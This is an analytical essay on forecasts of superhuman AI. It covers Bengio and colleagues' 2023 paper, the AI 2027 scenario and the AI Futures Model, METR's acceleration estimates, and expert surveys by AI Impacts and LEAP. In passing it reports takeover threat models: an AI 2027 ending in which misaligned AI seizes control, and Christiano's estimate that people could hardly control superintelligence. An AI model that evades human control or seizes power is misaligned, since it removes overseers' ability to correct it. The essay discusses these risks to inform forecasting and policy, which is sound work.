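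The automatic rules suit the uncertainty about dates well, because they would impose little burden if progress stalled. The research spending, however, would be the same whether superhuman AI arrived in 2030 or 2080. The case for it therefore depends on Bengio and colleagues' claim that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, and they do not estimate either harm.

### Objections and replies

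Much of the criticism relevant to the paper was aimed at earlier warnings or at its best-known authors. In September 2023, a month before the paper appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy research organisation, published an analysis arguing that the urgency about superintelligence came largely from extrapolating a recent trend. More data and computing power had produced better AI, but machine learning has had many short-lived trends, and nothing guaranteed that this one would last.

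Bengio had already accepted much of this in his FAQ. He agreed that researchers often solve one problem only to find another, and that there might still be a major undiscovered obstacle to superhuman AI. He wrote that his concern did not depend on larger models being enough, because well-funded groups were also working on the known gaps. In 2024 he repeated that progress might continue at the same rate or might stall, in which case human-level AI could take decades. The objection to extrapolation is therefore a good reason to doubt a confident date, but a critic would have to be nearly sure that the trend will fail before 2040 to reject the paper's conclusion.

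The best-known dispute began within days of the paper's release and was partly about timing. VentureBeat reported that LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had accused some technology leaders of wrongly believing that superhuman AI was "just around the corner" and would resemble current language models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, feared that exaggerating the risks would help lobbyists win rules that suppressed open-source AI. Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) reported that LeCun also told Hinton that he and Bengio were unintentionally helping companies that wanted to ban open research.

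Bengio answered in the same article that LeCun could not know that AI posed no such danger, because "nobody knows". He added that LeCun considered human-level AI plausible within a few years to a few decades, a range Bengio said he completely agreed with. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, they disagreed much less about when human-level AI might arrive than about what to do while that is unknown.

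Other critics argued that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In May 2023, Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, complained that Hinton was skipping over harm to marginalised people to worry about something more distant (Fortune, 2023). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, similarly objected that an open letter calling for a pause in AI training focused on hypothetical risks and so distracted from the regulation and enforcement needed immediately. PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quoted Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called another warning "self-serving hype".

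Bengio and his colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms are already evident, and that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. Bengio later added that people rarely ask others to stop discussing climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labour. These are good reasons to think that the two concerns can coexist, but they may still compete for legislators' limited time. Measuring that competition would take evidence on what governments did after the warnings. The objection is about priorities and does not affect the argument about the pace of AI.

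One of the authors, commenting under an online copy of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, valued the paper partly because leading academics from China and the West had written it together "with no participation from industry". That independence makes it harder to dismiss the warning as a company's attempt to hinder its competitors. But the group was not completely independent. By the time of the *Science* version, Jeff Clune was an adviser to Google DeepMind, several authors had founded or led companies, and Anca Dragan had joined DeepMind after the group wrote the manuscript.

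The authors' names are weaker evidence about timing. The group formed because its members agreed, so its size does not show how widely the field shares their view, and some of them are experts in law, history or psychology. Bengio also acknowledges that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. He takes this as a reason to allow for further surprises, which is fair, but it also means that even eminent AI researchers have been poor at predicting dates. The signatures are best treated as a reason to examine the argument on its merits.

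### What the lead authors said later

Bengio's public statements since 2023 do not show a steady move towards earlier dates. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Bengio predicted in October 2025 that major risks from AI could begin in five to ten years (2030 to 2035) and advised people to prepare in case they came sooner. This range is narrower than his earlier one, but it refers to major risks, not superhuman AI. He thinks AI could cause such risks without surpassing people at everything. By September 2026 he was warning in an interview that humanity was losing control of the technology, but he gave no date for superhuman AI (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026).

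Bengio has also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which aims to summarise the scientific evidence for governments. More than 70 experts took part in its first edition, along with a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. In his July 2024 essay, Bengio presented it as a record of wide disagreement about AI trends and even about current systems' abilities. Its contributors continued to disagree. Malcolm Murray, one of the report's authors, said many people had moved their timelines later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were, according to *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, an Irish Examiner article about Kokotajlo's revised forecast.

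Hinton, by contrast, conceded at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The "three-year alarm bell" in the article's headline refers to the view of the other speaker, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Later that month, Hinton said that AI was close to being able to develop its own successor without human help, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

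In an October 2026 interview, Hinton estimated that governments might have only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing if AI kept improving quickly and began to help develop the next generation of models, according to the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). This was the most specific period he gave that autumn. His reasoning matches the 2023 paper's, but he allows much less time. The estimate does not commit him to predicting superhuman AI by 2028, because safeguards have to be ready before the systems they are meant to control.

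## The case for superhuman AI before 2030

Most people who expect superhuman AI before 2030 rely on the same four-step argument. AI first takes over the programming in AI research, then starts deciding which experiments to run. This speeds up the research, which soon produces AI that is better than the best experts at almost everything. Bengio and Hinton have each described parts of this sequence. The AI Futures Project has described it in the most detail, first as a story and then as a mathematical model.

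### Why one step might lead to the next

The automation of coding is well under way. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites figures reported by OpenAI and Anthropic. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of users went from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much the companies use AI and don't show how much it speeds up their progress.

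Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, bases his case for the next step on mathematics, where AI has solved famous open problems. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things and value a proof partly for the ideas it leads to, while an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone knows why. Working through thousands of well-defined problems would therefore be worth more to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

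His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen the promise of its main ingredient, a technique called attention, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field lacked people persistent enough to combine known ideas, which AI now does well.

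Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that good measures of AI progress already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel was answering a reader, Cindy Wu, who objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work in AI research, because an AI can score well on a bad measure without becoming more capable. The measures Patel cites are reasonable, but a company still has to decide which ideas deserve a large and expensive test.

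The last step, from skill at AI research to skill at everything, has the least evidence behind it. Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems still can't edit his videos. But he argues that better learning methods tend to work across fields. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other tasks. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The precedents show that a new method can spread widely, but the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 still left large gaps, so another advance of that size might leave some too.

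### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, makes this argument through a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Early on, AI lets OpenBrain make a week and a half of progress on algorithms each week. AI takes over the company's coding in early 2027 and its research later that year, and by the end of the year it far exceeds human ability. In one of the story's two endings, AI that does not share human goals takes control. In the other, people keep control, but power passes to at most a few dozen technology leaders and government officials, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

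In the same introduction, a co-author suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least as quickly. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The group replaced the calculations behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model starts from yearly projections of the leading company's computing power and human staff, and adds AI labour as AI improves. Its main output is an estimate of how much AI can automate and speed up research on AI software.

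The original version used METR's time-horizon trend and a guess about the horizon required to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project then allowed for three things that could change the trend. Shortages of chips, money or electricity would slow it, and help from AI would speed it up. The horizon might also grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the last.

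By August 2026 the group thought this method had "huge weaknesses", mainly because nobody knows how long the horizon must be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

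An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, thought the gain was doubling every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028.

Kokotajlo's starting value for uplift was a compromise between very different estimates. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other values unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

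Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the threshold for each method himself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group admits that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views, though it tried to choose them before seeing the results.

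**Automating research taste.** The model measures research taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Lifland estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value per experiment as a median researcher. The time from an Automated Coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how fast that taste improves. Each further improvement in automated coding speeds up research less, because computing power limits experiments.

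**The intelligence explosion.** Once AI has taken over research, its research taste keeps improving, which makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas get harder to find. The balance between these effects determines whether each doubling of AI's boost to research takes more or less time than the one before.

Small changes in how long each doubling takes relative to the last have large effects. In the calculations behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, so if the first took a year, ten would take just over three years. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, and ten would take about 26 years. Extra chips would shorten that considerably. Lifland's settings are also very uncertain. The doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as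 sharply as in *AI 2027*.

In December 2025, after adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone who accepts the early steps of the argument can therefore still doubt that superintelligence will arrive before 2030. In August the group accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts.

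The group had to guess several values, including the thresholds for an Automated Coder, how far time-horizon growth exceeds an exponential, and how fast research taste improves. Kokotajlo's figure for the improvement in taste is about 30% higher than Lifland's. The model's conversion of AI research skill into general ability is also "very rough", so its dates for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) are less reliable than its dates for coding.

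### How the authors' dates have moved

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in 2032 | New model, in which early AI speeds up research less |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
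| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 | New estimates from coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic |

In December 2025, the group moved its dates later more because it had rethought its model than because of new evidence. The smaller effect it assumed for early AI accounted for about two years of the delay. The group also expected slower growth in computing power and staff, counted the computing power that experiments need, and revised its estimates of how time horizons grow. With Lifland's settings, each of these three changes added roughly a year.

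New evidence led to the change in April. After METR revised its test and measured new models, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

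The group's members had been inconsistent about whether to allow for government intervention. In August they also agreed to forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. Some of the change in their forecasts since then may therefore come from the change in assumptions, and the dates are too early as predictions for a world that decides to slow down.

By far the largest change came in November. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Less than three months later, he thought that SAR, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027, and he and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both later forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown.

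### Criticism of the timelines model

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published the best-known technical critique of the calculations behind *AI 2027*. Its main target was the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. If the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to five years (6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months), at which point the horizon is infinite. This happens whether today's AI can handle one-hour or one-minute tasks, so an assumption with little data behind it can matter more than what AI can currently do.

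The AI Futures Project keeps the assumption because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. An AI that can do this has no finite time horizon, so the trend must rise steeply at some point. This is a good argument that growth will eventually exceed an exponential, but forecasters can't use it to determine when that will happen.

The replacement model still had this weakness. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa accepts a good argument for faster growth eventually, but points out that changing one value, for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Kokotajlo found a smaller but still large effect in his own tests. When he assumed purely exponential growth and kept his other December settings, his date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date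 was 2030.

The group also conceded that its old model ignored the growing difficulty of software progress and had a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. The August update partly answers the criticism of time horizons, because a forecast based on coding uplift depends much less on whether growth is faster than exponential. But it depends on how well uplift can be measured, and the estimates Kokotajlo considered ranged from 1.04 to 4.

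### Why the dates moved so far in November 2026

METR's report estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. That implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times (1 plus 80% of 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

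A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress is a bigger change than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive, because AI progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training, which does not grow when people work faster. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the group reran its model to imitate the *AI 2027* scenario and found that the same speed-up arrived around April 2027. By this measure events were five months ahead of the scenario, although in August the group had judged that overall progress was only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

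Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for SAR:

| Method | Forecast date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
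| Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These five forecasts are not independent, since most of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. The earliest date is the least secure, because the group got it by keeping only the simulations that produced a result to which the model had given a very low probability. When a model has just been badly wrong, the few simulations that happened to match one number may not be right about what follows. The date also moved later when the group required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. The two extrapolations that give late 2027 and mid-2028 assume no further acceleration from automation, so they may be too late, although workers may overestimate how much AI helps them.

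The group explored several explanations for why the model missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion. Two of its findings are consistent with AI having become useful for judgement as well as coding earlier than expected. In the simulations that matched METR's estimate, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which was higher than the group had assumed in its simpler extrapolation. Each recent ECI point must also have increased research speed by more than earlier points did. In August, preliminary results from the company P-Zero Research had already indicated that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

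The forecasters had also underestimated progress for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Companies had recently gained a lot from training models by trial and error, and he doubted they could keep expanding this training as quickly. The researcher behind Redwood Research's analysis of large software tasks had likewise expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but reversed that forecast, partly because he now expected much larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. If much of the recent gain came from sources like these, it could fade even if AI kept helping with research, and the dates extrapolated from it would be too early.

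### The range of early forecasts

Paul Christiano gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He described such AI as much better than people at almost everything and said people would have very little chance of controlling it. His forecast is among the most striking because he has long worked on AI safety and once argued that progress would speed up gradually. He heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), his reasons included METR's findings and hundreds of new mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month.

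| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three by November 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR | Below 50%, but not far below, in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, and plausibly in 2027 |
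| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

Kokotajlo's forecasts come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, the other participant in that debate, put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing such AI before 2029 at about 20%. Hassabis and Legg co-founded DeepMind; the Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's estimate in October 2026, and Digg reported Legg's in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's target in October 2025, and OpenAI repeated it in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*.

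Legg and Christiano are further apart than their dates suggest, because they are forecasting different milestones. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match what people can typically do, which is much easier than surpassing the best of them, as Christiano's superintelligence must. Someone could therefore consistently think that minimal AGI will probably arrive before 2028 and that superintelligence probably will not. Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz are forecasting nearly the same milestone, and their probabilities differ only modestly. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

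Several of these views are recent. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind over about three months. Like Christiano and the AI Futures Project, he cites METR's report, so they agree partly because they are reacting to the same piece of evidence. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described what was happening inside their companies. He also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

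### What company leaders gain from early dates

AI companies can raise money, hire researchers and sell products more easily if they persuade people that superhuman AI is close. Even Patel, who also expects superhuman AI soon, describes the companies' mathematical results as side projects that hype future models. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is also a target, and companies may set ambitious targets to motivate their staff. OpenAI says it met its earlier goal of building an "automated research intern", based on its own assessment.

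These interests are a reason to discount the leaders' forecasts, but not to ignore them, because company staff see models and internal data that outsiders do not. The AI Futures Project gives their views a little weight for this reason. It argues that if nobody at the leading companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Some do think it is possible, which is some evidence in favour, though far from conclusive.

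Commercial interest explains some forecasts better than others. Since 2001, years before he helped to found DeepMind, Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Christiano sits on the board of a company's foundation but speaks as a private citizen. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and stopping would be costly for that company. The AI Futures Project has a different stake, since early dates support its call for a pause, but it published much later dates in December 2025 when its new model produced them.

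A company may also have reasons to play down its own acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when AI makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed it. According to 凤凰网, METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration at the time.

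Anthropic has made one of the boldest predictions of any company, that extremely capable AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes treating this prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of the things it implies, such as fully or almost fully automating AI research. The essay predicted that Anthropic would be wrong, and that in early 2027 AI would be speeding up research engineering at the leading companies by perhaps a factor of two. If METR's estimate is right, AI had already raised Anthropic's overall rate of progress by a factor of 1.7 in late 2026, which probably requires a larger speed-up in engineering than the essay predicted.

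## What surveys of researchers and expert panels predict

The forecasters who expect superhuman AI before 2030 chose to publish their views, and some of them forecast AI full time. Surveys also include researchers who have never published a forecast, and the median survey answers are decades later than those forecasters' dates. But individual answers vary widely. In 2023, about one in seven of the researchers who were asked one version of the question gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

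### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2022 round covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The number of respondents roughly quadrupled in 2023, when AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal.

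| Round | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | over 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts first gave the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and changed it to 2060 after improving its data cleaning.

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones, so a change of wording cannot explain the shift. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the wider choice of venues also had no notable effect on opinion, so researchers had probably changed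 their minds.

Researchers changed their forecasts much less for specific tasks. Both rounds included the same 32 tasks, and the date by which each had a 50% chance of being feasible moved earlier by only one year on average. For 11 of the tasks, it moved later. Some difference is natural because distant dates have more room to move, but HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, a cut of more than a third, while most of the tasks were less than ten years away and came only about a year closer. Researchers seem to have judged HLMI partly from a general impression of AI in 2023 and not by adding up their forecasts for individual tasks.

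AI Impacts sums up the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which points to another move towards earlier dates.

### How wording moves the dates

The 1,714 people who answered the question about tasks gave a combined date of 2047 for HLMI, while the 774 who answered the question about occupations gave 2116 for full automation of labour. The second date ought to follow the first closely, since occupations consist of tasks.

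Grace and colleagues do not know the cause of the 69-year gap, but they describe several differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to predict later dates. Some may have pictured robots doing physical work, which the word "task" brings to mind less readily. Others may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

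When respondents named the jobs they thought would be automated last, the largest group of answers, 91, was for computer and mathematical work, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. The AI Futures Project expects almost the reverse order, with programming and AI research among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Respondents may have just named jobs they knew well. But anyone who sincerely expects computer work to be automated last has no reason to expect AI research to speed up decades before full automation.

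Forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked respondents to name years for given probabilities or probabilities for given years. The combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people who named years, and after 34 years (2057) among people who named probabilities. AI Impacts gives both versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

The difference is even larger for full automation. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw answers, the median person who named years gave even odds within 70 years, while the median person who named probabilities gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. A journalist could report 2040 or a date in the twenty-second century from the same survey, depending on which of the four versions they picked.

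Some answers are less sensitive to wording. The survey includes four differently phrased questions about whether advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. In 2023, three of them had a median of 5% and the fourth had 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Those medians could agree partly because many people use 5% to mean "unlikely but possible", whereas there is no similar default answer for a date decades away.

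Sarma and colleagues misdescribe the HLMI question as asking when machines can do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey's definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, so a reader of their review would take 2047 as the date for a far easier milestone.

### How three answers become a curve

AI Impacts turns each respondent's three answers into a complete curve using the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail of late dates.

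Respondents who named years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve can match these almost exactly, reaching 10% at 4.9 years, 50% at 20 years and 90% at about 53 years.

The match is not always so good, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot pass through every set of three points. In one case Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. He attributes this partly to AI Impacts' error measure, which treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same miss near 50%, although the miss near 99% changes the odds far more. More flexible curves that match all three answers fix this problem for individuals but barely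 change the combined result.

AI Impacts then averages all the curves' probabilities for a given year. This choice matters much more. Among people who gave the probability of full automation within 50 years, the average answer was about 25% and the median was 10%, because a minority who gave high probabilities pulled up the average.

At later dates, the average is instead lower than the median. Suppose a quarter of respondents think full automation has almost no chance of arriving before 2500. The average probability cannot rise much above 75% before then, even if everyone else is certain that full automation will have arrived. The median does not depend on how extreme these answers are, so it starts below the average and later rises above it.

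| How Adamczewski combines the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, averaging probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, taking medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation using the original method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The 2843 date shows the effect of averaging most clearly, because it depends almost entirely on people who think full automation may never happen.

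Adamczewski prefers the combined figures because the two questions describe nearly the same event, and because he found that other writers quoted the earlier date for tasks far more often than the later one for occupations. He has only moderate confidence in combining them and very low confidence that medians are better than averages. The date of 2073 is therefore what the survey yields if both wordings deserve equal trust, and it is no more correct than 2047.

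No single year describes opinion on full automation well. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities respondents gave for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. An average of 50% falls between these clusters, so few respondents would give the year it is reached as their own forecast.

### How much the researchers disagree

Under Adamczewski's combined method, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than a 60% chance.

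In the raw answers, about 15% of the people who named years gave HLMI even odds of arriving within seven years, or by 2030. Among those who named probabilities, about 15% gave it at least a 50% chance within ten years, and a similar share gave it no chance. The early answers are the main reason the average forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2031, although the average does not reach 50% until 2047.

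Researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much". Forecasts of HLMI's timing vary so widely that many of those who thought their view was typical must have been wrong.

Forecasts also varied by background, with respondents who took their first degree in Asia giving dates for HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. The survey does not show why, but such a large difference between groups of qualified researchers suggests that technical knowledge does little to settle when HLMI will arrive.

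### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track how their opinions change. The founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, people who work in industry and policy, superforecasters and the general public.

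In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume this would happen and predict the year. The institute's definition requires a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk occupation.

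| Median answer, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Even odds of 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The experts' median forecasts also imply a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 if it arrives before 2100, or about 20% overall (0.8 × 0.25). This is far below the early camp's figures, but most governments would prepare for a flood or an epidemic with a similar probability.

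Most of the disagreement with the early camp is about how fast AI will improve, though parts of the institute's definition of AGI are strict. One desk occupation in which the best professionals still beat AI would be enough to delay AGI under that definition, as would a reluctant majority on the panel. But the AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to match or beat top human experts, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile of a profession, and Lifland and colleagues still gave it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.

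The panel's experts do expect AI to matter a great deal before 2050. The institute asked how important AI will be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity, a "technology of the century", at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10, the maximum. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and the same combined chance to levels 9 (24%) and 10 (11%). Since the median expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by then, many of them probably think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

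Their views had also shifted slightly over nine months. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the participants changed their answer by no more than one level.

### A dispute over one of LEAP's figures

In an early wave of LEAP, the institute gave panelists scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But it had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The blogger titotal and other critics pointed out that this predicted share is not the probability of the scenario.

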